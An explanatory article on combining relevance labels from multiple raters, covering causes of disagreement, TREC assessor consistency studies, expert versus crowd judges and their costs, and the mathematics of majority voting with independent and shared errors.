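# Combining relevance labels from several raters: majority votes, expert tie-breaks and agreement measures

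## What a relevance label is and why raters disagree

A relevance label is a rater's judgment of whether, or how much, a piece of text bears on a query. Search engineers collect thousands of these labels. They fix a set of queries, ask people to label the texts that a search engine might return, and score the engine by how many relevant texts it puts near the top. Two people who label the same text for the same query often give different answers, so many projects ask several raters and combine their votes into one label per text. How well that works depends largely on why the raters differed.

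Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, gave several raters the query "is cdg airport in main paris". A search engine might return a passage saying that Charles de Gaulle airport is about 25 kilometres north-east of the city centre. The query and the passage together make one item, which a rater using a binary scale labels 1 for relevant or 0 for not relevant. Almost anyone would label this item 1. A passage about taxi fares from the airport into town is harder to label, because it suggests that the airport lies outside the centre but does not answer the question. Two of the raters disagreed about this sort of passage. Both wanted distances or travel times before they would give a high grade, but one gave partial credit for travel costs and the other gave it only where the passage placed the airport in relation to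 Paris.

Graded scales exist for such in-between cases. The data page for the *TREC 2019* evaluation, run by the US standards institute NIST, lists four grades: not relevant (0), related or relevant (1), highly relevant (2) and perfect (3). Many measures still need a yes or a no, so NIST also split the scale in two, at different points for documents and passages. For whole documents, grades 1 to 3 count as relevant. For short passages, grade 1 means only that the passage is on the same general topic, and it counts as not relevant, so the taxi passage would end up as a 0. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of rater disagreement in language research, reports that ratings on fine scales vary more than the same ratings reduced to two values. Some projects try to make grades more consistent by splitting the decision into steps. In *NeuCLIRTech* (2026), a collection of Chinese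 technical abstracts, raters first decide whether the abstract has any information on the topic, and if it does, they grade how valuable it is.

Hand-labelled collections go back to the early 1950s, when a first attempt at testing retrieval systems failed because two competing groups could not agree on which documents were relevant. *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results* (Saracevic, 2008) describes the history since then. Cyril Cleverdon's tests at the Cranfield College of Aeronautics in the 1950s and 1960s established the method of using fixed documents, fixed queries and human labels, and the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) has applied it on a large scale since 1992. Nobody can label millions of documents for every query, so TREC's organisers merge the top results of many search systems into a pool for each query. Usually one assessor labels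 the pool, and everything outside it counts as not relevant. For the 2025 evaluation described in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026), NIST's assessors labelled results by hand for 22 information needs, and the organisers compared these labels with automated ones.

An item's reference label is the single label that a project finally treats as correct. It is also called ground truth or a gold label, though usage varies. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) keep "gold" for labels that a project treats as the truth, often because experts made them, and "silver" for labels that combine several raters' judgments, for instance by majority vote (the label most raters chose). They also insist on two terms from measurement theory, reliability and validity. Reliability is how far the labels would come out the same if other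 raters redid the work. Validity is how far the labels measure what they are meant to measure. If five raters all believe that "on the same topic" is good enough, they will all mark the taxi passage relevant. Their labels will be highly reliable, but they will not be valid if the project wanted passages that answer the question.

### Three causes of disagreement

Harvey and colleagues identify five sources of labelling problems, including careless raters and raters of the wrong kind, and Xu and Jurgens separate random variation from systematic variation. When combining votes, the most important causes of disagreement are accidental errors, consistent biases, and queries with more than one reasonable interpretation, because an extra vote affects each one differently.

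A slip is a mistake that the rater would admit to on a second look. Grossman and Cormack (2012), in *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, give clear examples from TREC's 2009 legal exercise. Teams searched a company's files for documents that matched a mock court request, and law students and contract lawyers then labelled a sample of the files as matching or not. One request asked for documents about the destruction or shredding of evidence, and a reviewer accepted a document that used the phrase "rip it to shreds" figuratively. Another asked about football, and a reviewer accepted a document whose subject line showed that it was about baseball. The teams could appeal the reviewers' decisions to a senior lawyer, who reversed 89 percent of the roughly 3,000 appealed.

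Grossman and Cormack sampled up to 50 of these reversals for each request and each direction of error, and asked whether a reasonable person could defend both answers for each document. The senior lawyer was plainly right in nearly 90 percent of the cases and the first reviewer in about 5 percent. Only about 5 percent were arguable, though Grossman and Cormack had expected most to be. They were not independent, since Grossman had been the senior lawyer for one of the requests. The reviewers also worked from detailed written guidelines, which leave less room for honest disagreement than a five-word web query does, so slips probably cause a smaller share of disagreements in ordinary search labelling. Where slips are the cause, more votes are a good remedy, because a second and a third reader will seldom make the same mistake on the same document.

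A steady bias is a tendency that a rater shows from item to item, such as grading generously. In *NormasTCU* (2026), a Brazilian Portuguese collection, four raters labelled 812 query-document pairs on a scale from 0 to 2, and they used the three grades in different proportions. Part of that difference may come from which pairs each rater labelled, although the raters produced 3,048 of a possible 3,248 labels, so at least three quarters of the pairs had all four raters. The labels differed by one grade on 28 percent of the pairs, and on 18 percent one rater gave a 0 where another gave a 2.

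Relevance can't be measured directly, so it is hard to tell from such figures which raters are biased. Grossman and Cormack ran a small game in which the right answers could be measured. They showed eleven people, most of them lawyers or judges, 25 drawings of the letter T and asked them to judge by eye which were taller than wide. Nine were, but one player picked 22 and two picked none. Asking the first player again, or adding ten more with the same bias, would leave the count far too high, and the majority would be wrong despite the extra votes. It would help to add raters with different biases, or to estimate each rater's bias and correct for it. Xu and Jurgens cite evidence that such biases are stable and related to personality. Agreeable people, for example, tend to rate more leniently.

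Raters can also disagree without anyone making a mistake, because a query can be ambiguous. Parry and colleagues, whose eight raters re-labelled part of a 2019 TREC collection, came across the query "dog day afternoon meaning", which may ask about the phrase or about the film of that name. A rater who has the film in mind marks a plot summary relevant and an explanation of the idiom not relevant, and a rater who has the idiom in mind does the reverse. If three out of five raters think of the film, the majority label favours the film, but a different five might have favoured the idiom. Even five hundred raters would only show more exactly how many people think of the film, not what the person who typed the query wanted.

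Raters can also interpret a query differently in less obvious ways. For "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy", one rater imagined the searcher as a patient's brother or sister who wanted to know what to expect. Another imagined someone with medical training who wanted only the link between the two conditions, and marked almost everything not relevant. One line in the instructions would have settled another disagreement, over passages for "do goldfish grow" that refer to the fish only as "it" or "they". Some raters accepted them because the search had evidently found them for a reason, and others held that a passage must make sense on its own.

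Clearer instructions are the natural remedy here, but the evidence that they work is limited. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025), which concerns judging whether one sentence follows from another, treats vague guidelines as a design flaw that better wording can often fix. Parry and colleagues gave raters fixed written descriptions of the need behind three queries and concluded that this reduced ambiguity. But their figures mostly compare a hard query with an easier one, rather than the same query with and without a description.

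Misjudging why raters disagree can also cost them their pay. Harvey and colleagues cite a study of annotation managers who treated all low agreement as rater error and refused to pay large numbers of workers, although disagreement on that scale more likely came from unclear instructions or from items that nobody could have labelled.

### Assessors tested against themselves

One way to isolate slips is to show the same person the same document twice, because a slip usually won't recur, while a bias or a fixed reading should produce the same label both times. Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson (2011), in *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements*, saw that TREC had been doing this by accident for years. Its pools contained many near-duplicates, because news agencies resend stories and websites copy each other, and the assessor for a query had often labelled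 both copies without noticing.

They took eight years of TREC labels and used cosine similarity, a measure of word overlap, to find pairs of documents that scored 0.9 or more. Hand checks of samples showed that about 3 percent of these pairs were not duplicates. They then counted the pairs with different labels, leaving out those where the assessor had marked both copies not relevant. In the newswire collections, assessors had contradicted themselves on 15 to 19 percent of the remaining pairs. In two web collections, the figures were 17 and 19 percent on a binary scale, and 19 and 24 percent with three grades. On the three-grade scale, 82 percent of the contradictions in one web collection and 72 percent in the other were between "not relevant" and "partially relevant".

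A rough calculation turns this into an error rate for one label. Suppose that every document in these pairs was truly relevant and that the assessor missed each copy independently with probability $e$. Among pairs with at least one "relevant" label, the share of contradictions is then

$$\frac{2e(1-e)}{1-e^2} = \frac{2e}{1+e}.$$

Setting this equal to 15 percent gives an $e$ of about 8 percent, and 19 percent gives about 10.5. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because some of the pairs must really have been irrelevant documents that the assessor once accepted by mistake. But they suggest that something like one label in ten on a relevant document would change if the same trained assessor read the document again. Scholer and colleagues regard their rates as a lower bound, since assessors should be no more consistent on documents that are merely similar than on copies. The test also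 can't detect steady biases or private readings of the query, because an assessor repeats them on both copies.

The contradictions were partly systematic. In three of the five groups of collections, contradictory pairs were significantly further apart in the labelling order than consistent ones. In the TREC-6 collection, they were 133 documents apart on average, against 32 for consistent pairs. Assessors seem to have forgotten their criteria or shifted them along the way. They also tended to repeat their previous label. In the larger web collection, they marked 20 percent of documents relevant overall, but 42 percent of those that came straight after a relevant one. Relevant documents may have been grouped together in the list, but in contradictory pairs, too, the second label tended to match the one the assessor had just given to the preceding document. When assessors for the TREC-6 queries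 ran their own searches and labelled the ranked results, so that similar documents came up close together, the rate of contradiction fell from 16 to 8 percent.

Experts also change their own judgments. Grossman looked again, blind, at ten of her own rulings from the legal exercise that Cormack had disputed or found arguable. She confirmed five, reversed three and called two arguable. Those were the hardest documents, so the results don't show how consistent her work was as a whole. In a newer experiment outside search, *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 crowd workers label 50 texts in each of four language tasks, such as spotting offensive posts, and repeat the work two weeks later. The workers agreed with their own earlier labels 74.2 percent of the time and with one another 66.7 percent. These texts were picked because earlier raters had disagreed about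 them, so the rates don't show how consistent raters are on texts in general.

Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use the two figures together to tell ambiguous texts from subjective ones, but this did not work. Two researchers who tried to sort the texts by hand hardly agreed on some of the tasks, and their sorting did not predict how consistent the workers were. The three causes are distinct in principle, but it is often impossible to say which one led raters to disagree on a particular item.

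### Ten documents and two raters

In a small example of combining labels, two raters, A and B, label the same ten documents for one query as 1 (relevant) or 0 (not relevant).

| Document | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rater B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Raters A and B both label documents 1, 2 and 10 relevant and documents 4 to 8 not relevant. They split on document 3, which only A labels relevant, and on document 9, which only B does. Each gives four relevant labels, so neither looks more generous than the other. The table doesn't show whether the splits are slips, by one rater or both, or come from A and B reading the query differently. The eight labels they agree on could also be wrong, because the table would look the same if both raters had misjudged a document.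 Documents 3 and 9 are tied at one vote each way, so someone else has to read them to break the ties.

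## Choosing between expert and non-expert raters

Someone still has to read documents 3 and 9. It could be the person who typed the query, a specialist in the subject, or a stranger paid a few cents per document to label online. *Relevance assessment* (Bailey, Craswell and colleagues, 2008) names three kinds of judge. A gold judge wrote the topic (the query plus a short note on what the searcher wants) and is an expert in the task behind the search. A silver judge is an expert in the task but did not write the topic. A bronze judge did not write the topic and is not an expert in the task. Harvey and colleagues use "gold" and "silver" for labels, but in this section the words refer to people.

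Bailey and colleagues compared the labels of all three classes of rater on topics from TREC's 2007 test of search inside an organisation. The classes agreed little with one another. Switching from one class's labels to another's changed search systems' scores and ranking by small but consistent amounts.

The abstract of *Relevance assessment* (2008) exists in two versions, which differ on whether bronze judges are good enough. In the version on Microsoft's site, they "may not be able to substitute" for experts, because the systems' relative performance changes. In NIST's record, which lists the paper under Soboroff, Bailey and colleagues, they may be able to substitute if people are careful about comparing systems. Gold judges are preferable in both versions, and later studies mostly cite the Microsoft one. A small shift in scores matters a lot when comparing two good search engines, but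 little when comparing a good one with a bad one.

### Three labels for each of 10,333 pairs

Bailey and colleagues could not ask their gold judges afterwards why they had disagreed with the other judges. In *On the Ordering of Pooled Web Pages, Gold Assessments, and Bronze Assessments* (2023), Sakai, Tao and colleagues avoided this problem by serving as the gold judges themselves. The seven researchers wrote 50 topics from their own interests, such as "PS5 price" and "Timnit Gebru Google", and pooled the results of 18 search runs, which gave 10,333 topic-document pairs, or about 207 per topic.

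Each pair got three labels on a three-grade scale. One came from the researcher who had written the topic, one from one of five students at Waseda University in Japan, paid by the hour, and one from one of five professional labellers at a Chinese company, hired through Tsinghua University. The students and labellers, who were the bronze judges, saw the topic writer's description as well as the query. Sakai and colleagues count anyone who wrote the topic as gold, whether or not they know the subject well, so their comparison is mainly about the asker's intent.

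| Judges | Highly relevant | Relevant | Not relevant | Share relevant | Seconds per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold (topic writers) | 1,373 | 1,806 | 7,154 | 31% | 25.7 |
| Bronze (students) | 1,591 | 3,158 | 5,584 | 46% | 20.8 |
| Bronze (professionals) | 1,776 | 1,986 | 6,571 | 36% | 40.7 |

Both bronze groups were more liberal than the gold judges, who wrote the topics, and the students were much more so. Sakai and colleagues measured agreement with weighted kappa, where 0 is chance level, 1 is perfect agreement, and a gap of two grades counts four times as much as a gap of one. Averaged over topics, kappa ranged from 0.435 to 0.532 between gold and bronze judges and was 0.458 between the two bronze groups, so the bronze groups agreed with each other no better than with the gold judges. None of the differences between these kappas was statistically significant.

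The students and the professionals differed more clearly when Sakai and colleagues used their labels to rank the 18 runs. On the 25 topics where all the judges saw the documents in the same order, the researchers compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. With nDCG, a common score that rewards relevant documents near the top, the professionals' ranking had a tau of 0.74 with the gold ranking, which was based on labels from the people who had asked the questions. The students' ranking had a tau of 0.49 with the gold ranking. The researchers also split these topics randomly into halves 1,000 times and checked how similarly the two halves ranked the runs. The average tau was 0.49 with the professionals' labels, 0.42 with the gold labels and 0.27 with the students'.

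Sakai and colleagues conclude that motivation and training probably matter more than a rater's class. The professionals spent about twice as long on each document as the students and had a reputation with their employer to protect, while the students left when the job was over. Their conclusion is plausible, but nobody measured motivation. The two groups also differed in experience, employer and country, and any of these could explain the gap.

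### What the topic writers had missed

As gold judges on the same 25 topics, Sakai and colleagues had marked 3,537 documents not relevant, but both bronze judges had called 439 of these relevant. The researchers then re-read the 218 that at least one bronze judge had rated "highly relevant". They now rated 34 of these highly relevant and 68 relevant, and kept 116 as not relevant. By the topic writers' own second opinion, the bronze judges had been right in 46.8 percent of these cases. Many of the notes on the documents upgraded to highly relevant amounted to "I don't know why I missed this".

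The rate varied a great deal by topic. Topic writers changed 14 of 15 labels for "PS5 price" but only 10 of 42 for "deep Web", and on three topics nobody changed any. Some changes were concessions on borderline cases, such as a page of chicken recipes that may or may not have been for chicken breast.

The second look made it easier to judge a document relevant. The researchers knew that two other people had marked each of these documents relevant, and they had about ten documents to read per topic instead of 207. The figure also covers only the strongest half of the disagreements, so it probably overstates how often the bronze judges were right in the rest.

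We can still roughly estimate how much a gold judge misses. The gold judges had found 1,592 relevant documents on these topics, and the second look added 102, so they had missed at least 6 percent of the relevant documents they would later accept. That is not far from the error rate of about one in ten suggested by TREC assessors' contradictory labels on duplicates. Even judges who know exactly what they want can overlook relevant documents when they have 200 to get through.

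Nobody re-read the opposite cases, the 235 documents across all 50 topics that the gold judge had called relevant and both bronze judges had not. They made up about 7 percent of the documents the gold judges called relevant. Some are probably mistakes by the gold judge too, but others may be documents whose value only the topic writer could see. A majority vote among the three labels would have overruled the topic writer on 1,130 pairs, or 11 percent. On the pairs the researchers checked, the vote would have been right slightly less than half the time.

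### Crowd workers and official assessors

Most non-expert labels come from crowd workers recruited through online marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Early researchers were optimistic about these labels. In *Can we get rid of TREC assessors?* (2009), Alonso and Mizzaro argued from preliminary experiments that crowdsourcing was a viable alternative. In a longer study in 2012, they had crowd workers re-label 206 topic-document pairs from two TREC collections and concluded that several workers' combined labels could replace an official assessor's. Sakai and colleagues note that Alonso and Mizzaro did not discuss how this would affect the ranking of search systems.

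Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2018), in *Crowd vs. Expert*, tested this on a much larger scale. They bought five crowd labels, at five cents each, for each of 4,991 web pages from TREC's 2014 Web Track, covering 50 general topics. Workers had to support each label by copying two or three sentences from the page. The majority vote matched the NIST assessor's label, reduced to relevant or not relevant, on 79.9 percent of the pages. The crowd was again more liberal, labeling about 54 percent of the pages relevant, compared with 45 percent for NIST.

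Using crowd labels hardly changed the ranking of search systems. Kutlu and colleagues used the ranking from all of NIST's 14,432 labels as a baseline. Against it, the crowd labels for 4,991 pages gave a Kendall's tau of 0.937, and NIST's own labels for the same pages gave 0.905. The researchers also randomly flipped 20 percent of NIST's labels for these pages, to imitate a crowd that made as many errors but without a pattern. Compared with the ranking from NIST's unaltered labels for the same pages, the flipped labels gave an average tau of 0.882, and the real crowd labels gave 0.947. So the crowd tended to disagree with NIST on pages that had little effect on the ranking.

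Two of the researchers then inspected 200 pages on which the crowd's majority and NIST differed. They labelled each page without seeing the other labels, then compared. They sided with the crowd on 48.5 percent of the pages, or 47 percent when the sample is weighted to represent all the disagreements. If they were right each time, and if the labels on which the crowd and NIST agreed were correct, the crowd's majority was right on about 89 percent of all pages and NIST on about 91 percent. Those assumptions are generous, but under them the 79.9 percent agreement rate seems a poor measure of the crowd's accuracy, because it counts every NIST mistake as a crowd mistake.

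Kutlu and colleagues sorted the reasons for disagreement into five groups:

- **NIST errors.** For the topic "Find Wilson's Disease Association website", an assessor accepted a page that was not the site and did not give its address.
- **Crowd errors.** Workers misunderstood the topic, for example by accepting a page about the disease itself. They also overlooked relevant text, or copied out a perfectly relevant sentence and then marked the page not relevant. Some were spammers who pasted in sentences from other pages.
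- **Different perceptions of relevance.** Raters set the bar at different heights. An assessor rejected a page with only the first four lines of a song that the searcher wanted, and the researchers would have accepted it. Raters also disagreed about pages that only linked to the answer.
- **Ambiguous topics.** An assessor evidently did not count home remedies or herbal remedies as "folk remedies" for a sore throat, and most of the crowd did.
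- **Technical problems.** Pages failed to load, sent workers to a different page or had lost their pictures.

The researchers attributed 21.5 percent of the 200 NIST labels and 37 percent of the 1,000 individual crowd labels to human error. Misunderstandings and overlooked text made up about 80 percent of the crowd's errors, and spam made up 16 percent. Much of the spam was easy to catch. A program found that 11.5 percent of all the crowd labels in the collection came with text from some other page. The researchers thought both labels were reasonable for 40 percent of the 200 pages, whereas about 5 percent of the cases in Grossman and Cormack's legal documents were arguable. This difference supports the earlier guess that honest disagreement plays a larger part in web search.

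How a project runs the crowd work also matters. On a sample of 370 pages, workers who labelled one topic at a time matched NIST on 78.1 percent, compared with 67.3 percent for workers who switched between topics. In an earlier, smaller study, the same research group found that long, specific instructions frustrated workers and left them less sure of their answers, so it used a short description and a simple scale.

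Crowd workers have since begun judging answers written by AI systems. For *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (2025), workers compared 1,352 pairs of answers that drew on retrieved documents. Each pair received five votes on each of seven aspects of usefulness, for a total of 47,320 judgments. The researchers weighted the votes by each worker's estimated competence when combining them, then checked a sample against expert judgments and found no evidence of systematic failure.

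### Specialist subjects

The less optimistic studies used more specialised material. Kinney and colleagues, in *How evaluator domain expertise affects search result relevance judgments* (2008), compared experts with generalists on queries about computer programming and biomedicine. The generalists made significant errors, paid too much attention to whether the query's words were prominent on the page, and disagreed with the experts about what some queries meant. Their errors affected the search systems' scores. The generalists' ratings improved when experts wrote a short statement of what the searcher was looking for.

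*Examining the Limits of Crowdsourcing for Relevance Assessment* (Clough, Sanderson and colleagues, 2012) compared two search engines at the UK National Archives. For 48 of the most popular queries in the archives' logs, 73 crowd workers labeled the top ten results from each engine, with about ten votes on each list. The only expert was an employee with two history degrees who had run the archives' search for about three years. The employee had not typed the queries, and so was a silver judge in Bailey and colleagues' terms.

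The expert and the crowd workers both preferred engine A, but the workers saw a much smaller gap between the engines. The expert judged 81 percent of A's results and 51 percent of B's relevant, while the workers' figures were 77 and 63 percent. Asked to rate how satisfied they would be with the results from 1 to 5, the workers gave A 4.18 and B 4.08, and the expert gave A 3.90 and B 2.60. The workers rated B's weak results too highly and somewhat underrated A's good ones, apparently because they lacked knowledge of the subject. A layperson can see that a page mentions the right regiment or parish, but may not know that it is the wrong record for someone researching it.

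The crowd did worst on the better engine and on informational queries, where the searcher wants to learn about something rather than reach a particular page. On informational queries, the crowd's scores for engine A had no correlation with the expert's across queries (−0.03). Clough and colleagues therefore doubted that crowd workers could help the archives choose between engine A and a possible improvement on it. They also found that the crowd's scores were further from the expert's on queries where the workers disagreed more with each other (a correlation of 0.54). Disagreement among workers can therefore help a project identify where it needs an expert, even when it has no expert labels.

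The optimistic and pessimistic studies therefore mostly answer different questions. Kutlu and colleagues wanted to rank many systems, and used general web topics, yes-or-no labels and five votes per page. The other two groups used programming, medicine or archives, where a page's wording is a poor guide to whether it helps. Kutlu and colleagues' data also weakly suggest that expertise matters more on specialist pages. On the 16 of 200 inspected pages that they judged to need expert knowledge, crowd errors rose from 37 to 45 percent of the labels, while NIST errors fell from 21.5 to 12.5 percent (two of the 16 pages).

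Clough and colleagues' comparison treats one expert's labels as the truth, so where the expert and the crowd differ, there is no way to tell whether the expert made a mistake. Sakai and colleagues' second look suggests that experts make such mistakes more often than people who hire a single expert tend to assume.

### Degrees of expertise in 2026 studies

Even among experts, it matters how close the question is to their own work. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) hired five experts, four of them with doctorates, to judge long reports that AI systems had written in answer to scientific questions. In one task, similar to relevance labelling, the experts marked the paragraphs that did not address the question. In the "near-expert" setting, they chose existing questions close to their field. In the "deep-expert" setting, they wrote new questions about topics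 they knew intimately, often from their own research. They were roughly silver judges in the near-expert setting and gold judges in the deep-expert one.

The researchers compared the experts' ratings with those of a language model on the same task. When judging which of two reports was more relevant, the model agreed with near-experts in 43.3 percent of comparisons and with deep experts in 54.7 percent. Chance could easily produce this gap, so it is weak evidence of a gain from expertise: there were only 60 comparisons in the near-expert setting and 75 in the deep-expert one. On overall quality, the model agreed with the near-experts more often than with the deep experts.

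In a follow-up, Hwang and colleagues picked 20 reports with strong disagreement and highlighted the 151 passages whose relevance the expert and the model had judged differently. They showed the expert the model's reasons, where it had given any, and let the expert keep the original label, switch to the model's or call the difference subjective. In both settings, experts kept their own label only 15 to 17 percent of the time. Near-experts switched to the model's label significantly more often than deep experts did (p = 0.004), while deep experts more often called the difference subjective.

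The test treats the 151 choices as independent, although they came from at most five people, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. The result is still a reason not to show raters a model's opinion before they have settled on their own. Near-experts may have switched because the model was right or because they lacked the knowledge to argue with it, and we can't tell which from the experiment. Hwang and colleagues recommend deep experts for judgments that depend on details of the subject. They think near-experts may be the better reference for checking whether a model judges as a general researcher would.

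A pilot study in astronomy shows that expertise helps little if the categories are unclear. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026), a non-expert and a professional annotation team each labelled 90 research questions by whether later papers had answered them, partly addressed them, posed them again without an answer or ignored them. Working only from abstracts, they gave the same label on 41 to 44 percent of the items (kappa 0.17). The non-expert put only 9 questions in the "not addressed" category, against the team's 24, which fits the pattern of non-experts being more liberal in judging relevance. The non-expert had also built one of the systems under test, but the systems' names and the models' labels were hidden during labelling.

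Mao blames the categories, since five language models did not agree well with either human rater. The professional team agreed with the models about as well as, or better than, it did with the non-expert, at 0.17 to 0.26. Even on the 31 items where the team was most confident, its kappa with the main model judge was only 0.11. Deciding whether a paper has "substantially" answered a question is harder than deciding whether a passage is on topic, so these figures are weak evidence about ordinary relevance labels. But they suggest that a project should have two people try out its categories before it pays for experts.

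### Prices and a rule of thumb

Clough and colleagues recorded a cost of $106.02 for just over three hours of expert work and $43.20 for about 45 hours of crowd work. If the expert labelled the same 960 results, that comes to 11 cents per result, against 4.5 cents for about ten crowd votes. The other prices come from very different tasks.

| Study | Raters | Pay | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|
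| Clough and colleagues | One archive expert | About $34 an hour | 11 cents per search result |
| Clough and colleagues | About ten crowd workers | Just under $1 an hour | 4.5 cents per search result |
| Kutlu and colleagues | Five crowd workers | 5 cents per label | 25 cents per web page |
| Hwang and colleagues | One scientific expert | $31 an hour | About $46 per question, with three long reports |

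The crowd's advantage in the archive study came almost entirely from low pay. If an expert earns $w_E$ an hour and takes time $t_E$ per item, and a non-expert earns $w_N$ and takes $t_N$, the price of one expert label buys

$$k = \frac{w_E\,t_E}{w_N\,t_N}$$

non-expert labels. The archive expert took about 12 seconds per result and the crowd workers about 18. At the pay of the time, one expert label cost as much as about 24 crowd labels. If the workers had earned $12 an hour, $k$ would have been 1.9, and even two non-experts would have cost more than the expert. The same calculation applies to Sakai and colleagues' collection. At their average speeds, the two bronze groups needed about 177 hours between them and the gold judges about 74.

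Language models are cheaper than both expert and non-expert raters. In *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, 10,556 model judgments cost $44.70, less than half a cent each.

An expert is worth the price when a non-expert would not notice that a document has the right words but is no help, as with medical queries or archive records. The person who asked the question has a different advantage, which is knowing what they meant. Written descriptions can sometimes convey this, as Kinney and colleagues' statements from experts did. But Sakai and colleagues' bronze judges had the topic writers' descriptions and still marked more documents relevant. When the difference between two good systems depends on fine distinctions, asking an expert or the asker directly is safer.

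Several non-experts are better at catching slips, and they find relevant documents that a tired expert has passed over. They suit general topics, large collections and comparisons between systems that differ a good deal. How many to ask depends on how accurate each one is, as the next section explains. Asking more of them cannot make up for missing knowledge, since people who all lack it tend to make the same mistake. Sakai and colleagues suggest that a project with enough money should hire well-motivated bronze judges as well as gold ones, so that each group can find what the other misses. In *Mix and Match*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2018) studied how to combine the two groups more cheaply by having them share the work on one collection.

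One careful rater is often enough when the label has a definite right answer. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) recommend that people labelling records of AI systems at work use a single careful annotator for objective features, such as whether a software command succeeded, or more than one to catch lapses of attention. They recommend several annotators for subjective qualities such as tone or harmfulness, and often domain experts for specialised topics.

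A relevance label is close to objective when the query has one clear answer, such as the name of the inventor of the World Wide Web, or when the person who wrote the query is labelling results for their own use. Even then, a single rater will miss things, and without a second set of labels the mistakes are hard to find. A project that relies on one rater should have someone else relabel a sample without seeing the first labels, then check the disagreements by hand.

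## Majority voting and how many raters it needs

A majority vote gives an item the label that most of its raters chose, counting every vote equally. If two of three raters mark the taxi passage not relevant, its reference label is 0. The standard way to calculate how often such a label is right comes from the French mathematician Condorcet, who in 1785 asked how far to trust a jury's verdict. The calculation applies only when a right answer exists, so it can't be used for an ambiguous query such as "dog day afternoon meaning".

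Suppose that $k$ raters label an item 0 or 1, that $k$ is odd, and that each rater picks the correct label with probability $p$, whatever the others do. The chance that exactly $j$ of them are right is $\binom{k}{j}p^j(1-p)^{k-j}$. The majority is right when $j$ is more than half of $k$, so its accuracy is

$$P_k=\sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k}\binom{k}{j}p^j(1-p)^{k-j}.$$

If three raters are each right 70 percent of the time, independently of one another, all three are right with probability $0.7^3 = 0.343$. Exactly two are right with probability $3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.441$, because any of the three can be the one who is wrong. The majority is therefore right 78.4 percent of the time.

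| Accuracy of one rater | 3 raters | 5 raters | 7 raters | 9 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.352 | 0.317 | 0.290 | 0.267 |
| 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.710 | 0.733 |
| 0.7 | 0.784 | 0.837 | 0.874 | 0.901 |
| 0.8 | 0.896 | 0.942 | 0.967 | 0.980 |
| 0.9 | 0.972 | 0.991 | 0.997 | 0.999 |

For a majority vote to be right 90 percent of the time, it needs five raters if each is 80 percent accurate, nine if each is 70 percent accurate, and about forty if each is 60 percent accurate. A little training that makes raters more accurate can improve the labels more than several extra votes.

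Each extra pair of raters also adds less than the pair before. Suppose $2m-1$ raters have voted and two more join. The newcomers change the result only if the first group decided by a single vote and both newcomers vote the other way. They may turn a wrong majority into a right one or the reverse, and the difference between those two chances is

$$P_{2m+1}-P_{2m-1}=\binom{2m-1}{m}\,p^m(1-p)^m\,(2p-1).$$

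At $p=0.7$ the successive gains are 0.084, 0.053 and 0.037. The last factor, $2p-1$, is negative when $p$ is below one half, so each extra pair of raters makes the majority less accurate. For example, if each rater is right 40 percent of the time, the majority vote of three raters is right 35.2 percent of the time.

The winning margin also affects how likely the majority label is to be right. Cournot (2019), in *Exposition of the Theory of Chances and Probabilities*, a translation of a nineteenth-century French treatise, gives the chance that a verdict is right when one side leads by $i$ votes as $p^i/(p^i+(1-p)^i)$, where $p$ is the chance that a single rater is right. At $p=0.7$, a 3–0 vote is right 93 percent of the time, but a 2–1 or 5–4 vote is right only 70 percent of the time, the same as a single rater. Projects that store only the winning label lose this information. Google Research's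 *Building better AI benchmarks* gives two examples with the same winning label, though the raters favour it much more clearly in one of them.

Condorcet also assumed that all voters are equally good. If one rater is right 90 percent of the time and two others 60 percent, the majority of the three is right 79.2 percent of the time, so the first rater alone would be more accurate. *On aggregating labels from multiple crowd workers to infer relevance of documents* (Hosseini, Cox and colleagues, 2012) compared majority voting with a method that estimates each worker's accuracy along with the labels. On crowd labels for book search, the majority vote was less accurate, especially with few labels per document and workers of uneven quality. A later section covers weighting votes by estimated accuracy.

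### Mistakes that raters share

Condorcet's formula needs raters whose mistakes are independent, meaning that one rater's error on an item makes another's no more likely. Keeping raters apart does not guarantee this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* points out that people who never meet can still rely on the same evidence, concepts and methods, which push their votes in the same direction. In relevance labelling, the document itself can mislead several raters in the same way, for example when the wrong archive record mentions the right regiment.

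Suppose that raters are right 80 percent of the time on nine documents in ten and 20 percent of the time on the tenth. A single rater is then right on $0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2=74$ percent of all documents. Three votes raise the accuracy on the ordinary documents to 0.896 and lower it on the misleading ones to 0.104, which gives

$$0.9\times0.896+0.1\times0.104=0.817.$$

| Raters | Accuracy if errors were independent | Accuracy with one misleading document in ten |
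|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.740 | 0.740 |
| 3 | 0.832 | 0.817 |
| 5 | 0.886 | 0.854 |
| 7 | 0.920 | 0.873 |
| No limit | 1.000 | 0.900 |

With three raters the difference is small enough to overlook. But under the formula, accuracy approaches 1 as votes are added. In this example it never exceeds 0.90, because a large panel is almost always wrong on the misleading tenth of the documents. The mistakes are also harder to detect. All three raters are wrong together on 5.8 percent of documents, compared with 1.8 percent if their errors were independent, and these labels look like the safest in the collection because they are unanimous.

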